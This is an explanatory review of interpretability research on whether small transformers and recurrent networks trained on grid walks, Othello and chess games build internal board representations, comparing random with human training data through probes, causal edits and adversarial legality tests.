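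The researchers trained 36 small transformers on the first eight steps of such walks, and all came within 0.015 per cent of the lowest possible loss. They compared the activations with three numbers: the walker's horizontal and vertical displacement, each divided by the number of steps taken, and the logarithm of the number of steps. After the first attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens, these three numbers explained 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the main networks' activations. This was true even in the world with obstacles, so the networks distinguished squares that they did not need to tell apart to predict the next step. Later layers converted this common map into the odds for each version of the world.

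The first layer built the map by averaging all the moves so far with almost equal weight, so left cancelled right and up cancelled down. The result is the walker's displacement per step. Tracking position this way takes a transformer very little computation, which may be why the model kept more information than the next step required.

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted almost equally well, and linear probes could read the walker's position from their activations too. But the same three numbers explained only 48 to 79 per cent of the variation in those activations. How cleanly a network represents its world therefore depends partly on its design, even when the data and the quality of its predictions are nearly the same.

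These results are hard to extend to board games. A walker's position is the sum of its moves, so a simple function could compute it from the raw input, and it would barely count as "learned" by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. No such sum gives the colours of the discs in Othello, because each flip depends on the board at that moment. The grid networks were also almost perfect predictors, and the researchers did not test them on unfamiliar kinds of walk. The results show that a network can keep more of the world state than its next prediction needs, but not whether an imperfect network learns more from random players than from skilled ones.

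## What do Othello models learn from random and tournament games?

The best-known comparison of random and skilled data uses Othello, and training on random games gave much better results. Li and colleagues trained two copies of an eight-layer transformer, one on 20 million random games and the other on 80 per cent of a collection of 140,526 tournament games. Vafa and colleagues later ran their compression, distinction and detour tests on both networks. The first two rows of the table come from Li and colleagues and the rest from Vafa and colleagues.

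| Measure | Untrained | Tournament games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Tiles the best nonlinear probe gets wrong | about 25% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no detours | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% random detours | – | 0.66 | 0.99 |
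| Legal games, 10% random detours | – | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Legal games, 10% detours to the lowest-ranked legal move | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first two rows already show a large gap between the two networks, although Vafa and colleagues write that the networks perform similarly on the older measures. The tournament network's top prediction is illegal about once in 19 moves, or three times in a full game, compared with once in 10,000 moves for the random-game network. A probe misreads about six of the 64 tiles in the tournament network and about one in the random-game network. The tournament network still learns a good deal about the board, since a probe misreads 16 tiles in an untrained network.

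The random-game network has not simply memorised its games. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million random games that never began with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, yet the network's illegal-move rate was still only 0.02 per cent. The result rules out memorised sequences, but it is weaker evidence about how the network handles unfamiliar boards. As Li and colleagues point out, the same moves in a different order can lead to the same board, so some boards from the missing games could still appear in training.

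### What counts as a random game

Li and colleagues say they generated their random data by "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree". Each leaf is a finished game, so this would make every possible finished game equally likely. Nanda and colleagues, who studied the same network, instead describe the moves as uniformly chosen, which is a different procedure.

Suppose a game opens with move a or move b, and there is one way to finish after a and three after b. If the players pick each move uniformly at random, half of all games open with a. If an experimenter instead picks uniformly among the four finished games, only a quarter do. Sampling finished games uniformly therefore favours moves that lead to more of them. In Othello, this method would almost never pick a game that stops early because one player has lost every disc, since that game is only one of an enormous number of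 finished games.

The program that generated the random games very probably chose uniformly among the legal moves at each turn, because nobody can count the finished games that could follow an early Othello position. If so, the network only needs to find the legal moves. If the program had instead sampled uniformly from all finished games, each legal move's probability would depend on how many finished games could follow it, which is much harder to compute.

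### How far to trust the gap

The compression and distinction scores probably exaggerate the difference between the networks, because a network that predicts skilled play can give weak but legal moves a probability below the 0.01 threshold, so they count as illegal. In random games, around ten legal moves often share the probability, so each gets about 0.1, well above the threshold.

In the compression test, a pair of histories fails if even one move is rejected, although its probability may have been 0.011 after the first history and 0.009 after the second. A network trained on random games gives few moves a probability near the threshold, but one trained on tournament games may give many. So a score of 0.00 does not mean that the tournament network treats the two histories as unrelated.

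The detour test is more convincing because it has no threshold. The perfect score without detours means little, because a network that always plays its top choice from the same starting position will produce nearly the same game every time. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, about 55 per cent of 60-move games contain no detour. The tournament network finished 66 per cent of its games legally, so it legally finished only about a quarter of the games that contained a detour.

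Detours are much less of a challenge to the random-game network because it was trained on random legal moves. Even its lowest-ranked legal move is not unusual, since it gives all legal moves similar probabilities. The detour test shows that the tournament network fails outside its usual games, but it doesn't test the random-game network on games unlike those in its training data. The closest test of that is the causal edit to boards that no legal game can reach, which the random-game network handled well.

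Li and colleagues also found some support for the rival view that skilled play requires tracking the board. They edited one tile at a time in each network's representation of the board and measured how much this lowered the probability of its top move. In the random-game network, the tiles that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the tournament network, many other tiles mattered too, which fits the view that good moves depend on the whole position. The evidence is a handful of example boards with no overall count, but it suggests that the tournament network uses more of its board representation than the random-game network does, even though that representation is less accurate.

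None of this shows that randomness itself made the difference, because the random set was also far larger.

### The board in the random-game network

The random-game network is the more closely studied of the two, and its representation of the board is accurate but imperfect. Nanda and colleagues' "mine" or "yours" probe classified 90.9 per cent of tiles correctly after the first layer and made about one mistake per four boards at its best layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu got almost the same figures in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), and their linear probe worked even on a one-layer network.

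The network finds the empty tiles first. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, collect the tiles players have already used, and a probe can tell empty from occupied tiles 98.9 per cent of the time before the first layer has finished. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted this "flipped" signal for one disc, the network's predictions moved most of the way towards the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped.

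The network's representation of the board becomes less accurate towards the end of the game, when it seems to rely partly on simpler rules for finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents the late board less accurately because it has these rules, or learned the rules because the late board is hard to compute.

### A bag of heuristics

A program for Othello would replay the moves in order and flip the discs after each one. An eight-layer transformer cannot do this for a 60-move game, because each step depends on the one before and the model has only eight layers. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) tentatively concludes that the network trained on random games instead combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

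One such rule applies when a player has just played on tile A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied. The network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but it is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move. In those cases, other rules correct the mistake in later layers. The represented colour of a tile moved back and forth between layers in many games, as expected if the network adds up rules that are usually but not always right.

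The researchers found a more orderly system for working out legal moves from the board. They counted each way a move can enclose a line of opposing discs as one pattern. A move in a corner, for example, can enclose one to six discs in each of three directions, which makes 18 patterns. The whole board has 1,036. They then looked for single neurons that are active exactly when one of a small group of these patterns is present. They scored each neuron by F1, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms. Neurons in three of the later layers covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns with an F1 above 0.99, and 90.6 per cent with an F1 above 0.9.

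Switching off one of these neurons usually lowered the probability of its corresponding move, but only by about 1.5 percentage points on average, so the network does not rely heavily on any one of them. In the last layer, switching off a neuron instead raised the move's probability by 15 points on average. The researchers suspect that these last neurons lower the probability of favoured moves so that all legal moves have equal probability. If so, this is further evidence that the training games were generated by choosing uniformly among legal moves at each turn, not by sampling uniformly from leaves.

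These findings are compatible with the network having a world representation. The rules on A4 and its neighbours are part of how the network computes the board, and the causal edits show that it then uses the result. A complete list of the 1,036 patterns would be equivalent to the rule for legal moves, so it would never fail on an unfamiliar board. The rules for colours are closer to shortcuts, because they can fail when several of them are wrong at once in an unusual game. The researchers suggest that this could explain the remaining 0.01 per cent of illegal predictions, though they had not examined those errors. They could not rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm. Several commenters on the post argued that many local checks in parallel may be close to the best a transformer of this size can do.

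### Learning new tasks

A network that organises its knowledge around the board should learn other facts about the board more easily. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* on five kinds of network trained on 20 million Othello games. All five predicted legal moves at least 99.2 per cent of the time.

The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network further on 100 examples of histories and their labels. They then checked how it labeled other histories, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that works from the board should give the same label to two histories that reach the same board and, across the repetitions, unrelated labels to histories that reach different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike, no better than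 an untrained transformer (0.708), and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, worse than the untrained one (0.843).

The networks were worse at telling two different boards apart when both allowed the same moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on these pairs, compared with 0.625 on pairs that allowed different moves, and the other four kinds of network showed the same gap. In a related test, the researchers trained a network to draw the whole board, and even its incorrect boards often had exactly the right legal moves. They concluded that the networks tend to group boards by which moves are legal next.

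This result can be consistent with a probe that reads 99.6 per cent of tiles correctly. The probe shows that the tiles are in the activations, while the labelling test shows what the network relies on when it has only 100 examples of something new. The labels were also random, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have opposite labels as two that share nothing. Even a network with an accurate record of each tile would tend to label the two similar boards alike. Boards with the same legal moves probably look more alike than other pairs, which could account for some of the gap. The histories were at most ten moves long, so the test covers only openings.

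The same paper reports more favourable results on more natural tasks. One task was to identify which colour has more discs, which a list of legal moves does not reveal. A transformer first trained to predict Othello moves got 95.6 per cent right, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch. It also did better at comparing black's discs in the top and bottom halves of the board, with 96.5 per cent against 85.5. The network had therefore learned a good deal about the board from random games beyond the next legal moves, even if it does not always use this knowledge when it learns something new.

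### Mixing games with different rules

Random games from a single set of rules cover only one kind of world. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and variants of it, with 20 million games of each. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of an enclosed line flip. In another, DelFlank, enclosed discs disappear from the board, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. The same list of moves can therefore produce different boards, depending on which game is being played.

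Networks trained on a mix of games predicted ordinary Othello almost as accurately as a network trained only on that game. The mixed networks scored 0.991 or 0.992 and the single-game network scored 0.995, on a scale where 1 means the network's probabilities match the true ones and 0 means it does no better than giving every tile the same probability. An edit that used the probe for one game changed a mixed network's predictions for the other game almost as effectively as an edit that used that game's own probe, which shows that the mixed networks did not build a separate board for each game.

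Ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip often stay compatible with the same moves for a long time, so predicting well requires tracking both possible boards. The network did this with one shared board representation and a small additional signal, computed in its middle layers, that marks the tiles where the two boards differ. Changing this signal could shift the network's predictions towards either game. Before any move had settled which game was being played, the network gave moves legal only in ordinary Othello 48 per cent of the probability it placed on moves legal in just one of the games. Shifting the signal towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68 per cent, and shifting it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1 per cent.

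With DelFlank, the network did not keep track of both boards. DelFlank allows so many more games than ordinary Othello that random DelFlank games almost never stay legal in Othello for long. Of 20 million DelFlank games, about 19,500 should still be legal in both games at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. On longer histories that were legal in both, a middle-layer probe for the ordinary board was about 99 per cent accurate, but the probe for the DelFlank board was only 67 per cent accurate, though it was highly accurate on typical DelFlank games.

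So a network can represent the state well in most random games and still lose it in legal histories that its training data almost never contain. Here the loss barely affected the network's predictions, because such a history nearly always comes from ordinary Othello and the best prediction can ignore the other board. Some of the information remained, since pushing an early layer towards DelFlank raised the probe's accuracy to 77 per cent. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures and one size of network, so it is unclear how rare a kind of history must be before a network stops tracking its state.

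## How does the source of chess games affect board tracking?

The tournament set in the Othello comparison was too small to separate the effect of the players' skill from the effect of the number of games. Chess players have recorded billions of games, so researchers can train one network on human games and another on a comparable number of random ones. With comparable amounts of data, most of the advantage of random games disappears, and the network trained on human games does better on some tests.

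### First results from human games

Toshniwal and colleagues proposed chess as a test of state tracking and used their move notation as a built-in probe. They gave a network the first 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game and the start square of the next move. They checked whether the piece on that square could legally go to the end square the network predicted. A network trained on 15,000 high-quality games predicted a legal end square 74 per cent of the time, and one trained on 200,000 games did so 97.7 per cent of the time.

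Training on more games mainly taught the network which piece stood where. With 15,000 games, 168 of 1,000 predictions moved a piece in a way that its type never moves, such as a bishop going sideways. With 200,000 games, one did. Mistakes that depend on several pieces fell less sharply. Moves through a blocking piece went from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check went from 40 to 12.

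The network trained on 200,000 games by skilled players was less reliable about moves those players had passed over. When the start square belonged to a piece that could have moved but that the player did not choose, 91.9 per cent of the network's end squares were legal, a lower share than for the piece the player moved. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that this is because real games contain "meaningful" moves, and the other piece often has none. Part of the drop comes from a different mix of pieces. The king accounted for 13 per cent of the moves that players chose but 32 per cent of the alternatives, and king moves are hard because the king may not step onto an attacked square. But the network also did worse on king moves alone. When the king was not already in check, the network moved it into check in 4 of 101 cases where the player had moved the king, and in 31 of 296 cases where the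 player had moved something else.

Karvonen then showed that a network trained on enough human games can track the board accurately. The top moves of his larger network, trained on 16 million Lichess games, were legal 99.8 per cent of the time. Linear probes read 99.6 per cent of squares correctly from its activations, compared with about 75 per cent for an untrained network. That is about one wrong square in every four boards, similar to the best probes on the Othello network trained on random games. But he had no chess network trained on random games to compare it with.

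### Six datasets and one design

Balogh and Jelasity compared random and curated games by training the same 86-million-parameter transformer on three sets of each. They used four training objectives on each set, which gave 24 networks. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second replaced the player's move as the target with equal probabilities for all legal moves. The other two were these same objectives with a board probe trained together with the network.

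To attack a network, the researchers started 1,000 games from different ten-move openings in its training data. The adversary played White, and the network played Black, always choosing its top prediction. The network failed if that prediction was an illegal move or wrongly ended the game. The table gives the results for ordinary next-token prediction. In the last column, the adversary picks the move that makes the network give the highest total probability to illegal replies.

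| Training games | Legal top predictions | Squares a probe reads correctly | Same, pieces only | Games failed, random White | Games failed, White seeks illegal replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% | 84.2% | 60.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1% | 91.8% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86% | 95.5% | 88.1% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.4% | 90.1% | 74.7% | 82.3% | 100% |
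| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77% | 96.4% | 88.6% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85% | 97.0% | 91.8% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

Training on more games improved results for both random and curated games. The two smallest sets gave fairly similar results, but this is only a preliminary comparison of random and curated sets of the same size. Among the three large sets, the legal-move rates are almost identical, and the curated games gave better results on every other measure in the table.

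This is close to the opposite of the Othello result. It also holds with a different architecture and a different way of choosing moves. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with the newer LLaMA architecture, the networks trained on the large random, Stockfish and Lichess sets failed in 70, 30 and 23 per cent of games against a random White player. When the original networks sampled from their top four predictions instead of always taking the first, the figures were 70, 33 and 25 per cent.

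The probe scores are weak evidence that training on curated games improves board tracking, because each probe was tested on the kind of game its own network was trained on. The difference in failures against a random White player is stronger evidence, because it is far larger and White's moves come from the same source in every case. If anything, random moves should favour the network trained on random games.

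### What counts as a failure

Much of that difference has little to do with tracking the board. Balogh and Jelasity broke the failures down into illegal moves and false predictions that the game had ended:

| Training games | All failures, random White | Illegal move | False ending | Not accounted for | Average moves after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 million | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% | 107 |
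| Stockfish, 8 million | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 52 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 50 |

The two categories should add up to the total, but for the random-game network they fall 42 points short. Balogh and Jelasity do not explain the gap, which seems to depend on how long the games last. It is two or three points against the three kinds of opponent whose games end after about 50 moves, and 22 points against one whose games last 97 moves. The missing failures therefore probably happened after move 150, the length of the longest training games, where a network may produce output that is not a move.

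The random-game network reaches that point more often because it has not learned to win. Against a random opponent, the Lichess network soon finishes the game, while the random-game network plays twice as long and so has twice as many chances to make an illegal move. Dividing the average game length by the share of games with an illegal move gives roughly one illegal move per 1,150 moves for the random-game network, one per 1,030 for the Lichess network and one per 430 for the Stockfish network. By this rough measure, the random-game and Lichess networks are about equally good at making legal moves. The Stockfish network may do worse because White was always Stockfish in its training games, so a White player who moves at random is especially unfamiliar to it.

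False endings are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on the dataset. Every random game ends according to the rules, for example by checkmate or stalemate, so a false ending is a mistake about the board or the history. But 70 per cent of the Lichess games end early, mostly because somebody resigns, so a network trained on them can reasonably predict an ending in a lost position. This probably explains why the ranking of the two networks reverses when White plays the legal move to which the network gives the highest probability. The Lichess network then fails in 29 per cent of games and the random-game network in 17 per cent. Most of the Lichess network's failures are false endings, and only 3 per cent of its games contain an illegal move, compared with 6 per cent for the random-game network.

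False endings also inflate the failure rates under the strongest attacks. When White chose the move that gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply, the random-game network failed in 97 per cent of games, with 50 points of this coming from false endings and 45 from illegal moves. The Lichess network failed in about 38 per cent of games in total. This is still slightly better than the random-game network's 45 per cent for illegal moves alone, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the totals.

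The random-game network was best at recognising when a game had ended. Balogh and Jelasity gave the networks complete games that ended in checkmate or stalemate and counted how often each network predicted the end after the last move and nowhere earlier. The random-game network did so in 68 per cent of games, the Lichess network in 31 per cent and the Stockfish network in 25 per cent. Resignations in the Lichess training games may have lowered that network's score, but they cannot explain the Stockfish network's, because its training games contain none. Recognising checkmate requires knowing that the king is under attack and that no legal move can save it, so this is a demanding test of board tracking. However, Balogh and Jelasity do not say whether the test games were random or skilled, and random ones would have given the random-game network an advantage.

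### The same targets in different positions

With ordinary next-token prediction, the choice of games determines both the positions the network sees and what it has to predict in them. What it has to predict directly affects the attack results, because the network always plays its top choice. Random games are harder to predict, so the random-game network spreads its probability over more moves, and an illegal move needs much less probability to become its top choice. This biases the attack results against the random-game network, whereas the threshold in the compression test biases results in its favor.

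The objective that gives equal probability to all legal options removes this difference. Every network then learns the targets that suit random play, and only the positions come from random or skilled games. On unseen games of its own kind, the Lichess network then made fewer illegal predictions than the random-game network, so skilled games evidently contain enough varied positions to teach the rules that apply in them. A random White player gave a different result:

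| Training games, all legal options as target | All failures, random White | Illegal move | False ending | Not accounted for | Average moves after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 million | 87.4% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 131 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 91.3% | 17.8% | 2.3% | 71.2% | 129 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 91.4% | 15.1% | 1.6% | 74.7% | 132 |

Now that none of the networks prefers good moves, all their games last about equally long, and the random-game network makes the fewest illegal moves, about one per 2,100 moves, compared with one per 870 for the Lichess network and one per 730 for the Stockfish network. The amount of data cannot explain its lead over the Lichess network, because the Lichess set contains more moves. Both sides play aimlessly in these games, so the positions soon resemble those in random games, and training on such positions seems to help. This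 is probably the best evidence for the coverage hypothesis in the chess results, but it comes from a single training run for each dataset and shows only that random games are better training for random positions.

The total failure rates in this table are a poor measure of how well the networks learned the rules of chess, since most of the failures seem to come after move 150. Balogh and Jelasity take this sudden collapse as evidence that the networks lack an abstract representation of the board that would work at any length. A simpler explanation is that their main design, GPT-2, learns a separate code for each place in the sequence, and the codes beyond the longest training game are never trained. Even a network with a perfect representation of the board could fail when it reaches them. The LLaMA networks encode sequence position differently, and Balogh and Jelasity found that some of them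 could still predict legal moves beyond move 150. But the LLaMA networks trained on the large datasets with this objective still failed in 84 to 92 per cent of games against a random White player, so position codes may not be the whole problem.

### Random openings

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network looked reliable because its own strong moves kept bringing the game back to familiar positions. They therefore started games from random legal openings instead of Lichess ones. The table shows how often the network trained by ordinary next-token prediction failed in these games. The strongest attack here seeks the single most likely illegal reply.

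| Opening | Random White | Strongest attack | White plays the network's favourite move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from Lichess games | 11% | about 38% | 29% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% | 20% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% | 24% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% | 35% |

The strongest attack's success rate is 48 percentage points higher after 60 random moves, 30 by each player, than after a Lichess opening. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network has not captured the true rules for how moves change the board. The result shows at least that the network's reliability depends heavily on how familiar the position is.

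This result does not show that random training games would have been better. The network trained on 10 million random games failed more often, even though its tests started from positions ten moves into random games, which should have suited it. It failed in 67 per cent of games against a random White player and 97 per cent against the strongest attack, though false endings and very long games inflate these figures, as before. Balogh and Jelasity also did not test this network from human openings, which would be unfamiliar to it.

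The openings differ in length as well as in how unusual they are. A game that starts after 60 moves reaches the 150-move limit 50 moves sooner than one that starts after ten. A comparison with 60-move openings from human games would have separated the two effects.

Karvonen's experiments suggest another reason for caution, which is that a network may imitate weak players after random opening moves. Counting draws as half a win, his larger network scored 70 per cent against the weakest setting of Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 17 per cent after 20 random moves. In a blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, he argues that a good predictor should play worse in these games, because people who open with random moves are probably weak players. A probe that estimated the players' skill from the network's activations classified 99.4 per cent of these games as low-skilled.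 When he added a vector for high skill to the activations, the score rose to 43 per cent, so about half of the lost performance seems to have come from imitating weak players. These scores measure playing strength rather than legality, but a network that plays weakly will also take longer to win and so have more chances to make an illegal move.

Some failures in strange positions may come from imperfectly learned rules rather than from poor board tracking. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to predict Stockfish's best move from the current board, so it had nothing to track. All its moves were legal on ordinary boards. The share of legal moves fell to 97 per cent on boards with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three queens, and to 90 per cent on artificial boards with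 up to 15 knights. The training set contained no such boards. Training on strong moves alone can therefore teach rules that mostly carry over to unfamiliar boards.

Removing one kind of position from otherwise normal data is a more controlled way to study coverage. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess networks only on games without any checks, then tested them on the reply to the first check in other games. These networks ranked the move played first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for networks trained on all games. But the test compares only legal moves, so a network could do well on it without having learned that a player must get out of check.

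They therefore also used pairs of boards with the same two moves, one legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. Among networks that had never seen a check, the smallest preferred the legal move on both boards in 65 per cent of pairs and the largest in 78 per cent. Networks trained on the full data did so in 93 to 97 per cent, while a network that ignored the board would score zero. Games without checks had taught the networks a good part of the rule, perhaps because players never expose their own king to attack, but learning the rest required positions that those games did not contain.

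These experiments test only one missing rule, or random positions in only the first part of a game. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 10 million games for testing whether networks can track the exact board state from lists of moves.

### Does the network use the board?

Balogh and Jelasity also make the more basic objection that the board a probe reads may have little to do with the moves the network predicts. If so, better probe scores would not be evidence of which data help a network learn the rules.

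Training the networks together with a probe raised the probe's accuracy in reading the board from between 95 and 97 per cent to at least 99.99 per cent on the three large datasets. But the networks hardly became more reliable. Against a random White player, the random-game network's failure rate rose from 67 to 70 per cent of games, while the Lichess network's fell from 11 to 8 per cent.

Joint training seemed to help in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random opening moves, the Lichess network with a joint probe failed in 34 per cent of games against a random White player, compared with 50 per cent for the network without one. Against the strongest attack, the rates were 80 and 86 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity call the benefit of joint training negligible, which fits the results from ordinary openings better than the results from random ones. With only one network of each kind, the improvement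 could also be due to chance.

They also had White choose the moves that most increased the probe's errors. The probe then read the board less accurately, but the networks made illegal moves less often than when White moved at random. Under this attack, the random-game network made an illegal move in 54 per cent of games and the Lichess network in about 6 per cent. Of these illegal moves, 86 per cent for the random-game network and 81 per cent for the Lichess network were also illegal on the probe's board, so an error in the network's board was rarely the cause.

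Finally, they computed how the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the next-token prediction, and how to improve the probe's reading of the board. The two directions were almost at right angles in every network, so changing the activations to make the board more readable would have almost no immediate effect on the next move.

Karvonen's causal edits suggest the opposite. He found a piece that his network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. Over 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of legal moves from 41 to 92 per cent. Adjusting the strength of the edit for each position could raise it to about 98 per cent.

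The network used the edited board to choose moves for other pieces. Merely discouraging it from moving the deleted piece could have raised the share of moves legal on the edited board, but would not explain why the share legal on the original board fell from 99.9 to 85.4 per cent. Since 92 per cent of the moves were legal without the piece, at least 6.6 per cent of all moves must have been legal only because it was gone, such as moves onto its square. The edits were crude, however, and also made the probe's readings of the remaining pawns less clear.

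The two sets of results are probably compatible, because they concern different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, while Karvonen's best edits changed the middle ones. When he edited only the fifth layer of his eight-layer network, 85.5 per cent of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5 per cent when he edited only the last layer and 41 per cent with no edit. By the last layer, the network has already computed its move, and any board information left there may no longer affect that move.

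A network can also make an illegal move on a correctly read board because it fails to apply the rules. The most common errors in Balogh and Jelasity's attacks included attempts to move a piece that could not move, for example because it was blocked or could not stop a check. A network can make this mistake even if it represents every piece's position correctly. Their results are good evidence against relying on a last-layer probe to compare datasets. They did not edit the middle layers, so we don't know whether networks trained on random games use their board representations more than networks trained on human games.

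## Does board tracking learned from human chess survive random positions?

A network trained to output the board instead of the next move has to track the board no matter who is playing, so only the choice of positions still matters. Toshniwal and colleagues had already found that access to the board during training helps networks with few games to learn from. In Chess-World-Model, Walker and Lyons train networks to output the board on a much larger scale, using 10 million human games from Lichess.

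Their networks receive the moves one at a time and must output the full position after each as 75 labels. Of these, 64 give the contents of the squares. The other 11 give the player to move, the castling rights, any possible en passant capture (a special pawn capture), the turn number, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which can make the game a draw. Training gives all the labels equal weight, and a position counts as correct only if all 75 are right.

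A network that loses track of White's king in a human game can still guess g1, where the king usually stands after castling, and will often be right. In a random game, that guess will nearly always be wrong.

### Unfamiliar positions

Walker and Lyons tested the networks on 10,000 new human games and 10,000 random ones. The human games average 69 moves and the random ones 328, so they also made a version of the random games cut to human lengths. The table gives the share of positions that their largest networks, with 35 to 43 million parameters, got exactly right. SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet are recent recurrent network designs.

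| Network | Human games | Random games, human length | Random games, full length | Full length, ignoring counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.10% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.64% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.01% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.43% |

Most of the board tracking that the networks learned from human games carries over to random games of the same length, but they get roughly 30 to 100 times as many positions wrong as in human games. They tracked at least 99 per cent of human games without error, but only 74 to 89 per cent of the random games. When the transformer made an error in one of these random games, it got about eight positions wrong on average.

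The networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of positions than on new positions of a familiar kind. About 77 per cent of the positions in the human test games were also absent from the training data, and the networks got at least 99.93 per cent of these right.

Every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training data, so new moves don't explain the errors either. But some of these moves must be very rare in the training data, because people nearly always promote a pawn to a queen, while a random player chooses another piece three quarters of the time. Walker and Lyons suggest testing promotion, castling and en passant separately, which could show whether rare moves or unusual arrangements of pieces cause most of the errors.

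The benchmark does not show whether random training games would have worked better, because Walker and Lyons trained only on human ones.

### Longer games

The networks do much worse on full-length random games, and Gated DeltaNet drops from second best on the shortened games to last. The table shows how the share of exactly correct positions falls as random games go on.

| Moves played | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
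|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| 80–100 | 89.75% | 86.50% | 96.01% | 95.07% |
| 160–180 | 79.95% | 80.17% | 88.99% | 86.80% |
| 240–260 | 72.82% | 82.01% | 88.26% | 13.23% |
| 320–340 | 37.61% | 34.53% | 46.44% | 1.25% |
| 400–420 | 0.04% | 14.34% | 20.74% | 0.00% |

Gated DeltaNet's accuracy collapses mostly because it gets the counters wrong. Between moves 240 and 260, it gets about one label in 75 wrong per position, enough to make most positions count as errors. Over all full-length games, it gets both counters right in only 66 per cent of positions, but it gets the whole board right in 87 per cent, a higher share than every other network except Mamba-3. After 500 moves, no network gets any position exactly right, although all still get at least 93 per cent of the labels right. Few human games last that long, so the networks had little chance to learn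 such high turn numbers.

The networks also make more mistakes about the board itself in full-length games, getting 8 to 19 per cent of boards wrong, compared with at most 3.4 per cent at human lengths. Length may not be the only reason, because positions late in a random game are also less like those in human games. Separating the two effects would require very long games with ordinary-looking positions.

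*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) offers one explanation for failures on long sequences. A long sequence can push a recurrent network's memory into states that it never reached in training, and the network has not learned to make predictions from them. Training existing Mamba-2 models for just 100 more steps, starting from a wider range of memory states, enabled them to handle sequences of 32,000 tokens. If the same is true in chess, some of the errors late in games come from training that covered too few of the network's internal states, and more varied chess positions might not be the only way to reduce them. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) found that large language models have trouble with long games too, with even GPT-4o reconstructing chess positions less accurately from longer lists of moves.

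### Transformers and recurrent networks

A recurrent network can update its record of the board after each move, while a transformer has only a few layers to work out the position from the list of moves. As this difference would suggest, small transformers track the board less accurately. The table shows the share of positions that are exactly correct in random games as long as human games.

| Parameters | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
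|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 million | 12.4% | 19.4% | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| About 8 million | 39.1% | 74.7% | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| 17–21 million | 92.5% | 94.4% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| 35–43 million | 97.4% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 98.7% |

The small transformers also do badly on human games. At 8 million parameters, the transformer gets 74 per cent of human positions right, while the recurrent networks get 97 to 99 per cent. The gap closes as the networks grow, and the largest transformer does better than SLiCE on the shortened random games. The transformers also gain layers as they grow, from one in the smallest to six in the largest.

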